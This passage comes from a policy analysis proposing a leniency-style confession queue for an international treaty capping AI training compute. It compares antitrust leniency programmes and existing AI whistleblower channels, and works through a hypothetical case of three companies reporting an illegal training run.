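The draft does not exclude guilty insiders from protection. The forms of retaliation it bans include "civil or criminal actions", so the engineer who wrote the illegal code could argue that nobody may prosecute them. A prosecutor could reply that the charge was for the training run, not the report. The prosecutor's reading seems more natural, because a ban on retaliation normally protects people from punishment for speaking up, and a promise of immunity would need clearer words.

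Article X covers only individuals, so a company that confessed could not rely on it. A government that discovered an illegal training run in its territory would have to stop it and report it to the international body, but would get nothing in return. Each country would also need a secure system for researchers to report restricted discoveries they made by accident. This system is the closest thing in the draft to a channel for confessions, though the draft does not guarantee that researchers who use it will escape punishment.

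### Rewards and signed statements

Scher and colleagues left payments to whistleblowers out of the draft, warning that governments might see such payments as rewards for citizens who betray their own countries. Scher is more favourable to them in the follow-up paper, citing the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

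Scher lists 28 ways to verify a ban on AI research and puts whistleblowers first for finding secret projects. Inspectors can look for large clusters, but some research needs very little hardware. He cites a finding that developers worked out around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably detect every cluster of that size. But he also expects AI systems to do more of the research, which may leave fewer people who know about a secret project.

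Another of his mechanisms would require at least five employees from different divisions to sign regular statements that their company was doing no banned research. A company that broke the rules would have to deceive these employees or persuade them to lie. Those who lied would know about the breach and share the blame for it, so to report it safely they would need immunity as well as protection from their employer.

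### Other proposals

Several proposals rely on whistleblowers. A 2023 draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, included protections for them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes as highly feasible and estimates that governments could set them up in less than a year.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes a system in which one country checks whether another is following rules on large-scale AI development and use. The two countries would agree in advance on what insiders may disclose. An insider could describe a suspected violation and tell inspectors where to look, but could not hand over models, data or code except through technology that protects confidentiality.

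That limit suits a whistleblower's tip better than a company's confession. A leniency applicant normally has to supply all its evidence, and in an AI case the most important evidence might be the code. The company could get a marker by describing the breach, but inspectors would probably have to examine the code at the company's premises before the company could perfect the marker.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO to cap training computation. Any training run above the cap would be a breach. After a fixed period, a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the cap. Finke concentrates on how the agreement would end, not on how insiders would report breaches, but one of his assumptions is relevant to reporting. He expects countries to comply mainly to protect their reputations if they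 cannot switch off each other's AI infrastructure.

A government in that position has a reason to keep a local company's confession secret, much as the authority in Garcia and colleagues' model delays a case to protect its own firms. Insiders could bypass such a government by reporting directly to an international body.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) argues that an international whistleblower programme could deter countries from breaking an agreement by making them more likely to get caught. It also notes that there are few empirical studies of whistleblowing. The case for these programmes therefore rests largely on reasoning and on examples from other fields, such as finance.

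### Channels that already exist in the EU

The EU has no treaty limits on AI to enforce, but the European Commission's AI Office enforces part of the EU's AI Act and runs three reporting channels.

| Channel | Who may use it | What they may report | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whistleblower tool** | Individuals with a professional connection to an AI provider | Breaches by providers of general-purpose models, or involving other AI systems the Office supervises | Yes |
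| **Complaint tool** | Any person or organisation | Breaches involving AI systems that only the Office supervises | No |
| **Downstream provider channel** | Companies whose AI systems contain another company's general-purpose model | Breaches by the provider of that model | No |

The European Commission launched its AI Act whistleblower tool in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without revealing who they are, according to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page. AIWI, a group that advises AI insiders, warned potential users that legal protection against retaliation for reporting breaches of the Act was not due to begin until August 2026.

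A company's directors can use the whistleblower tool, but the company itself cannot. It could file a complaint, but the complaint tool is designed for accusations, and a company that named itself would only be supplying evidence for its own punishment. The Commission promises confidentiality in its descriptions of both tools but does not mention immunity.

They also do not rank reports by time, so a company that reports a breach an hour before another company reports the same one gains no advantage. According to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page, each complaint receives a reference number, but only so that the person who filed it can refer to it later.

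The AI Office must get the complainant's consent before passing a complaint to a national authority, much as a competition authority needs a waiver to share a leniency applicant's confession.

The lack of immunity matters less to employees under the AI Act than it would under a treaty. The Act punishes providers, mainly with fines, so an employee who helped break it usually has more to fear from the company than from the regulator. If a treaty led governments to imprison researchers, an employee who had helped break it would need immunity from prosecution, which none of these tools can provide.

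### California's protections

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that American whistleblower laws tend to protect people only if they report on an approved subject and follow the set procedure. It identifies the treatment of contractors as a central question for AI.

California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025. As enacted, it protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at developers of the most advanced models. They may report a breach of the Act, or a serious danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. The Act covers a narrower group than the EU's tool, which is open to contractors and to employees in any role.

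The Act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them. A company may therefore have to report its own failures, but the Act gives it no immunity for doing so and no advantage for reporting before a rival. The EU also has a system for receiving reports about AI companies, but no queue for companies that want to confess.

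## Designing a confession queue for an AI treaty

Existing publications describe most of the parts of such a queue. BIAC described a marker that one office could register with many authorities. The ECN+ Directive's chapter *Leniency Programmes for Secret Cartels* combines a main application with short national ones. Scher and colleagues describe a treaty limit, an international body and inspections. Idowu and colleagues come closest to joining the two fields, but they study AI agents that report each other for colluding.

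The main draft treaties do not combine these parts, so the four designs, the scenario and the suggested rules below are new analysis except where a source is cited. No government has tried them. All the companies and their numbers are hypothetical.

### Four ways to arrange the queue

| Design | Where a company files | What first place covers |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate queues** | With each national regulator and with the international AI body | Only the authority that received the report |
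| **One international queue** | Only with the international body | Every member state |
| **Shared queue** | With any regulator or the international body | Every member state, from the moment any of them receives the report |
| **Main filing plus national filings** | In full with the international body, and in short form with each regulator | The international queue, and each national queue from the date of the short filing |

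Antitrust now has separate queues. A shared queue goes further than BIAC's one-stop marker, under which any authority could still turn an applicant away if another company had already applied there. The last design copies the EU's summary applications.

### Two reports, forty minutes apart

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the MIRI draft. Aster, a developer in country A, and Birch, a developer in country B, have secretly started a run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Cobalt, a supplier in country C, sold them 2,000 undeclared H100 chips, which are in a warehouse in country B. If the chips work at half their theoretical speed, the run passes the limit on its twelfth day and finishes after five weeks. All three countries have signed the treaty, and each can punish all three companies.

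At 09:00 on the twelfth day, Aster sends country A's regulator a thin report that admits to an illegal training run with Birch but leaves out the chips' location and the supplier's name. At 09:40, Cobalt sends the international body its delivery records, the chips' serial numbers and the warehouse address. Neither company knows about the other's report.

| Design | First in country A | First in countries B and C | First with the international body |
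|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate queues** | Aster | Nobody yet | Cobalt |
| **One international queue** | Cobalt | Cobalt | Cobalt |
| **Shared queue** | Aster, if its report is complete enough | Aster, on the same condition | Aster, on the same condition |
| **Main filing plus national filings** | Aster | Nobody yet | Cobalt |

With separate queues, Aster is safe only in country A. Its engineers logged in to computers in country B, where they could face charges and Birch can still file first. Cobalt filed first with a body that has no penalty to waive, and has not yet reported to its own regulator in country C. Aster and Cobalt both have more filings to make that morning, and a leak from any of those filings could prompt Birch to file.

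Under a single international queue, Cobalt is first everywhere. Aster confessed forty minutes earlier, but to country A's regulator instead of the international body, and the regulator could use that admission against Aster. The treaty could require regulators to forward misdirected reports, but if those reports kept their original filing time, the result would be a shared queue. Cobalt's main risk is that a national prosecutor ignores the international body's ranking.

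If a bare admission is enough to claim a place in a shared queue, Aster is first everywhere. Governments would then give Aster immunity even though Cobalt led them to the warehouse. Cobalt could get at most a lighter punishment, so the next supplier in its position might keep quiet. Aster could still lose its place by missing a deadline.

Under a system with a main filing and national filings, Cobalt has to send short filings to countries B and C before anyone else does, and it is already too late in country A. In the EU, the Commission can often make such a split irrelevant by taking over the whole case. An international AI body could not take a criminal case away from country A's prosecutors, so Cobalt could still be prosecuted there.

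The shared queue is the best of the four, because the first company to confess cannot lose its place by filing with the wrong office. It also requires the most trust, since each government has to accept a filing time that another government's regulator recorded. If governments refuse, the most likely fallback is a main filing plus national filings. EU governments settled for that, although they had more reason to trust each other than the parties to an AI treaty would. One international queue is simpler than either, but a company that cannot safely reach the international body would have nowhere else to confess.

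### What a first report has to contain

If regulators accept a bare admission, inspectors will not know where to go. If they demand a full account, Aster will spend days interviewing engineers while the training continues. A workable minimum would have five items:

- who the applicant is
- which limit it believes someone has broken
- whether the activity is still going on
- where the chips and any copies of the model are, as far as the applicant knows
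- who else took part, and which other authorities the applicant has told.

The EU's list for markers has no equivalent of the fourth item, the location of the chips, which is the most urgent one here. An applicant that does not know the location could leave it out. Aster has been sending code to those chips for twelve days, so it could hardly claim not to know where they are.

Aster's report should count only from when Aster adds the location. If the regulator points out the gap at 09:10 and Aster fills it by 09:30, Aster is first. If Aster replies at 09:50, Cobalt is first. This rule would make the companies race to supply the facts that inspectors need most.

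Idowu and colleagues suggest something similar for AI agents, with smaller rewards for late or partial disclosures. They also warn that false reports could overwhelm whoever has to check them. A company that admits its own crime has less reason to lie than one that only accuses a rival, but it may still exaggerate the rival's part. Immunity should therefore depend on inspectors confirming the report's main claims.

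### Whose clock counts

Under the ECN+ Directive, an applicant can ask for a written receipt that gives the date and time of its application. This receipt is enough if everyone trusts the authority. But Country A's regulator might help its own developer win by stamping 08:55 on a report that arrived at 10:00.

A shared electronic log would make this much harder. Software can turn a report into a short fingerprint, called a cryptographic hash, which does not reveal the text but changes if anyone alters a word of it. Aster would send the hash to the log, which would record the time it arrived, and every member would copy the log as it grows. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a related use of hashes, to check that a developer's confidential claims match what it has declared elsewhere.

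A fingerprint should hold a place in the queue only if the report itself reaches an authority within, say, an hour. Otherwise Aster could log a sealed confession on the first day of the run and reveal it only if inspectors came close to discovering the breach.

Two reports could still arrive in the same second, or a fault could make their order unclear. Giving both companies immunity would be a mistake, because conspirators could then agree to file together as soon as an investigation began. In Motta and Polo's model, leniency that is open to everyone can make a secret agreement worth forming. Immunity should go to the company whose report does more to help inspectors stop the breach, and if the two reports are equally useful, the authorities can draw lots.

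### When the breach is wider than the report

DHL lost its place in Italy's leniency queue because its application there was narrower than the one it filed in Brussels. A shared queue avoids that mismatch because each company has only one report to update, but companies can still dispute what a report covers.

For a limit on training, it makes sense to count breaches by model. Aster's place in the queue should cover all the training of the model it reported, including every copy. Otherwise Birch could copy the half-trained model, continue training it elsewhere and claim first place for a "new" breach. A different model would be a separate breach, and if Aster added it to its report later, its place for that model would date only from the update. This would settle a question that the ECN+ Directive leaves open for cartels.

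A company in second place also needs a reason to report further breaches. Under the directive, if an applicant for a reduced fine supplies compelling evidence that the cartel was more serious, the authority must ignore the extra facts when it sets that applicant's fine. With the same protection, Cobalt could reveal a second shipment of chips without increasing its punishment.

The limit may change between the breach and the report. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules from 1997 still largely work, while AI changes in cycles of 6 to 24 months. A treaty should judge each run by the limit in force during that run, so that a company knows what it is confessing to.

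### Deadlines for a run that is still going

A 30-day marker would be far too long here, because if Aster obtained one on the twelfth day, Birch could finish the run a week before the marker expired. The deadlines therefore have to come in stages.

| Time after the report | What Aster must do |
|---|---|
| **At once** | Preserve evidence, keep the report secret and follow inspectors' instructions |
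| **Within 24 hours** | End its part in the run and help inspectors take control of the chips |
| **Within 5 days** | List every copy of the model and everyone who can use it |
| **Within 30 days** | Supply the code, logs, contracts and witnesses |

Aster should not always stop training immediately. If training halts at 09:05, Birch will notice and may move a copy of the model. Another day of training adds about 8.5 × 10²² operations, or 3% of the planned run. That is usually a smaller danger than a missing copy, which inspectors might never find. If the model has already shown dangerous abilities, inspectors should order an immediate stop.

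The 24-hour stage matches the MIRI draft, which gives a country 24 hours to admit inspectors once the Executive Council calls for an inspection. During that time, officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave it. But the draft sets no deadline for the Council to decide, which could take much longer.

Immunity should also not let Aster keep the model. A cartel member with immunity can keep whatever profits remain after compensating its customers, but a pardoned developer that kept an illegal model would still have what the treaty was meant to prevent.

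### Who hears about the report

The published drafts favour wide disclosure. Article IV of the draft treaty accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on superintelligence, requires a government that discovers an illegal training run to report it. The international body keeps information about declared runs confidential, but if it finds a violation, it gives every member enough information to judge for itself. Scher and colleagues would pass everything to the United States and China.

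In a shared queue, someone has to compare Aster's report with Cobalt's to check whether they concern the same run. A small team at the international body could do this and tell the regulators only that a company has taken first place. Even that may reveal who reported, because few companies can train a model of this size. The team should therefore wait until inspectors are ready before alerting governments more widely, but no longer than 24 hours.

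The alert could also put people in danger. The MIRI draft allows a member with credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty to sabotage the work with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, to use military force. It presumes that an unauthorised run above the limit has that aim. A confession that includes an address is very good evidence, so Aster's managers might fear that their report would lead to an attack on the warehouse. The draft requires such actions to end once inspectors verify that the developer has surrendered or destroyed its chips. A confession queue needs an earlier safeguard, a promise that no member will attack a site while its owners or users are handing it over.

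### Losing first place

Under the ECN+ Directive, a company cannot get leniency if, while considering an application, it destroyed evidence or told anyone except competition authorities about its plan to apply. Aster should lose its place in the queue for the same conduct, or for hiding a copy of the model.

At the European Commission, nobody moves up when the first applicant forfeits its immunity. Promoting the next company makes more sense under an AI treaty. Cobalt may know about a hidden copy, and the prospect of first place would encourage it to come forward. It might also falsely claim that one exists, so inspectors should confirm the claim before they change the order.

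Idowu and colleagues warn that AI agents might take turns colluding and confessing in order to collect the rewards. Companies could do the same to gain immunity, so a company that has received it should have to wait perhaps ten years before it can qualify again.

### Only prosecutors can promise not to prosecute

Being first in the queue gives little protection if a prosecutor in another member country can ignore it. The best solution is for every member to pass a law, before the queue opens, that binds its prosecutors to the ranking.

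Article 23 of the ECN+ Directive is a partial precedent for protecting employees from punishment. But it also lets countries weigh an employee's help against the interest in punishing them. An AI treaty should not copy that option, because the engineer who wrote the illegal code is the most useful witness and also the person prosecutors will most want to charge.

Some governments may refuse to bind their prosecutors. They could promise instead not to use the confession, or anything they find because of it, against the company or staff who confessed. To make that promise enforceable, the prosecutor should have to prove that any evidence used against them came from another source.

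Either promise has to cover more than the treaty offence, because Country B could drop the charge of illegal training and still prosecute Aster's engineers under secrecy or export laws for the same acts. The protection should extend to any offence committed through the reported conduct or by reporting it, but it need not cover unrelated crimes such as bribery.

### When a government is part of the breach

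If country B's government ordered the run, any design that requires a filing there is dangerous, because the regulator can warn Birch or arrest whoever files. In a shared queue, Cobalt can report in country A or to the international body and still hold first place in country B. Country B may refuse to honour that place, but it learns about the report later than if Cobalt had filed there.

Getting inspectors into the country is harder. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that governments tend not to make formal challenges when a great power backs the violator. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to accuse another.

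A confession could also trigger an inspection without a vote, once the international body had confirmed that the report met the minimum. In the MIRI draft, the United States or China could block an inspection. *Article X* of If Anyone Builds It would suit an automatic trigger better, because it allows the international body to conduct challenge inspections itself.

Governments would object that a company could confess falsely to get inspectors into a rival's laboratory or a military base. Scher's suggestion of search warrants is a reasonable compromise. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, would have to approve each warrant. The judge could examine Cobalt's delivery records within hours. The MIRI draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country could also apply to inspections that follow a confession.

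A powerful government could still refuse entry. The other members would then have Cobalt's evidence and know that the government had refused, which is more than they would have had without a confession, but they might not be able to stop the run.

Companies in a complicit country will rarely confess, because they cannot quickly move their buildings and bank accounts abroad, whereas employees can at least leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and interviews in neutral places with guarantees of safety. Foreign partners such as Cobalt are probably the best hope of a corporate confession.

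### Classified evidence

If Country B has classified the project, Aster would commit a crime by handing over the code. In the United States, information about nuclear weapons design is secret by default, and Scher cites this as a precedent for protecting AI research ideas.

The treaty could separate the facts needed to stop a training run from the evidence needed to prove a breach. Members would agree in advance that nobody breaks secrecy law by reporting a site, the number of chips or the names of the participants. The code and the model would stay where they are, and inspectors with security clearance would examine them there.

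*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a simple version of such an arrangement. A developer loads information onto a computer that its own representative guards. Employees check the claims about their own work, and the inspectors take away only a hash. Inspectors could take a hash of Aster's code on the first day, so that nobody could replace the code unnoticed before the inspectors had permission to read it.

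That permission may never come, so Aster's deadline should pause while a government withholds it. Otherwise, country B could make Aster lose its place in the queue by doing nothing.

### Employees who report before their employer

A large AI project tends to involve hundreds of employees, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Builders, security guards, chip and energy suppliers, and finance staff may also know about a hidden data centre. Any of them could report it before Aster's board has met.

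US antitrust law puts companies and their employees in the same race for immunity, as Pillsbury explains. An AI treaty would do better to consider them separately. Every employee who comes forward and cooperates should be safe from prosecution, because an employee cannot find out whether a colleague has already reported, and a second witness is valuable.

A company should be able to get immunity until inspectors know enough to find the run. If an engineer sends them the warehouse's address at 08:30, Aster can no longer get immunity by confessing at 09:00. If the engineer knows only that colleagues are using unexplained chips, Aster still can. This rule gives the company a reason to hurry, but a vague tip does not remove its reason to confess.

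*A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) supports a broad amnesty for employees. It models staff in Britain's National Health Service who privately agree with a whistleblower but stay silent because they took part in the wrongdoing and fear punishment. Amnesty for everyone who supports the report removes that fear and makes colleagues more willing to speak. The paper cites cartel leniency as a direct precedent, but amnesty for everyone suits only witnesses, whom inspectors want in large numbers. Giving it to companies would remove their reason to race to report first.

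Employees also need a way to report without their employer noticing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that inspectors secure a building near the developer's offices and that the developer regularly send relevant staff there. If every visit lasts the same amount of time, nobody can tell who reported something. The building could also connect directly to the shared log.

### Countries outside the treaty

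Finke assumes that some countries outside an agreement would have a smaller but still significant ability to develop advanced AI. Suppose country C is one of them. Cobalt can still report to the international body, and the members can promise not to punish it, but they cannot stop country C from prosecuting it for revealing secrets.

They can offer Cobalt continued trade. The MIRI draft would keep AI chips and the equipment to make them away from countries that don't join, so an exemption from those controls could be worth more to a supplier than release from a fine. The exemption would have little value for a company whose staff and customers are all in country C.

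A member could also leave the treaty after a confession. Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. If country B gave notice on the day of Cobalt's report, it would still have to admit inspectors for four months, which is long enough for Cobalt to complete its evidence but probably not for a trial. Promises of immunity should therefore outlast a country's membership. Members may also disagree about whether a country has left. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

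### How far the comparison with cartels holds

The comparison with antitrust works best when several independent companies share a secret that inspectors would struggle to discover. Aster, Birch and Cobalt each hold evidence against the others, and each has reason to fear that another will confess first.

A confession queue also works better for a limit on training than for a ban on research. Inspectors can count the operations in a training run, and a company knows roughly how many it has used. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same chips can train medical models and cyberweapons, so inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. Under a research ban, a company may not know whether its work is illegal, and so whether it has anything to confess.

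Many breaches would involve too few companies for a race to confess. A developer that secretly trains a model on its own chips has no partner that could report it first, so the risk of exposure has to come from suppliers and employees. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. That is a reasonable pool of potential witnesses, though it may shrink as AI systems take over more of the work.

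The stakes may also be too high for ordinary penalties. In the two-firm example at the start, each firm stood to gain €40 million from the cartel and faced a fine of €100 million. A firm did better to confess if it thought its partner was more than 37.5% likely to confess. If a secret model is worth €1 billion to each developer and the fine stays at €100 million, that threshold rises to about 95%. A fine of €2.5 billion would bring it back to 37.5%. Even a very large fine may fail to persuade a developer that expects its model to give it lasting power, although its engineers may still fear prison.

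Governments have even less reason to confess. If a breach mainly harms a government's reputation, as Finke expects, confessing publicly may cause that harm, and a pardon cannot undo it. The treaty could treat a government's prompt report of a breach on its own territory as compliance. This would help a government that had failed to notice a run, but not one that had ordered it.

A new treaty would also have no enforcement record. In the two-firm example, cutting the chance of detection from 10% to zero raises the threshold only from 37.5% to about 44%. The larger problem is that if inspectors have never found a hidden run and nobody has ever confessed, Aster has little reason to think that Birch is even 10% likely to confess. The first American leniency programme attracted about one application a year, even though the Department of Justice was already prosecuting cartels.

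Members would therefore have to make it risky to stay silent about a breach before the queue could prompt many confessions. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing, with inspections when something looks wrong. Scher adds sting operations, in which officials might pose as customers for undeclared chips, so that Cobalt could never be sure a secret buyer was genuine.

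An opening amnesty could supply the first cases. For a few months after the treaty took effect, anyone could declare hidden chips without punishment, and inspectors could use those declarations to look for the rest. The amnesty should cover only chips that companies hid before the treaty took effect, or it would reward early cheating. Even so, members should expect few confessions until inspectors have found a hidden run on their own.
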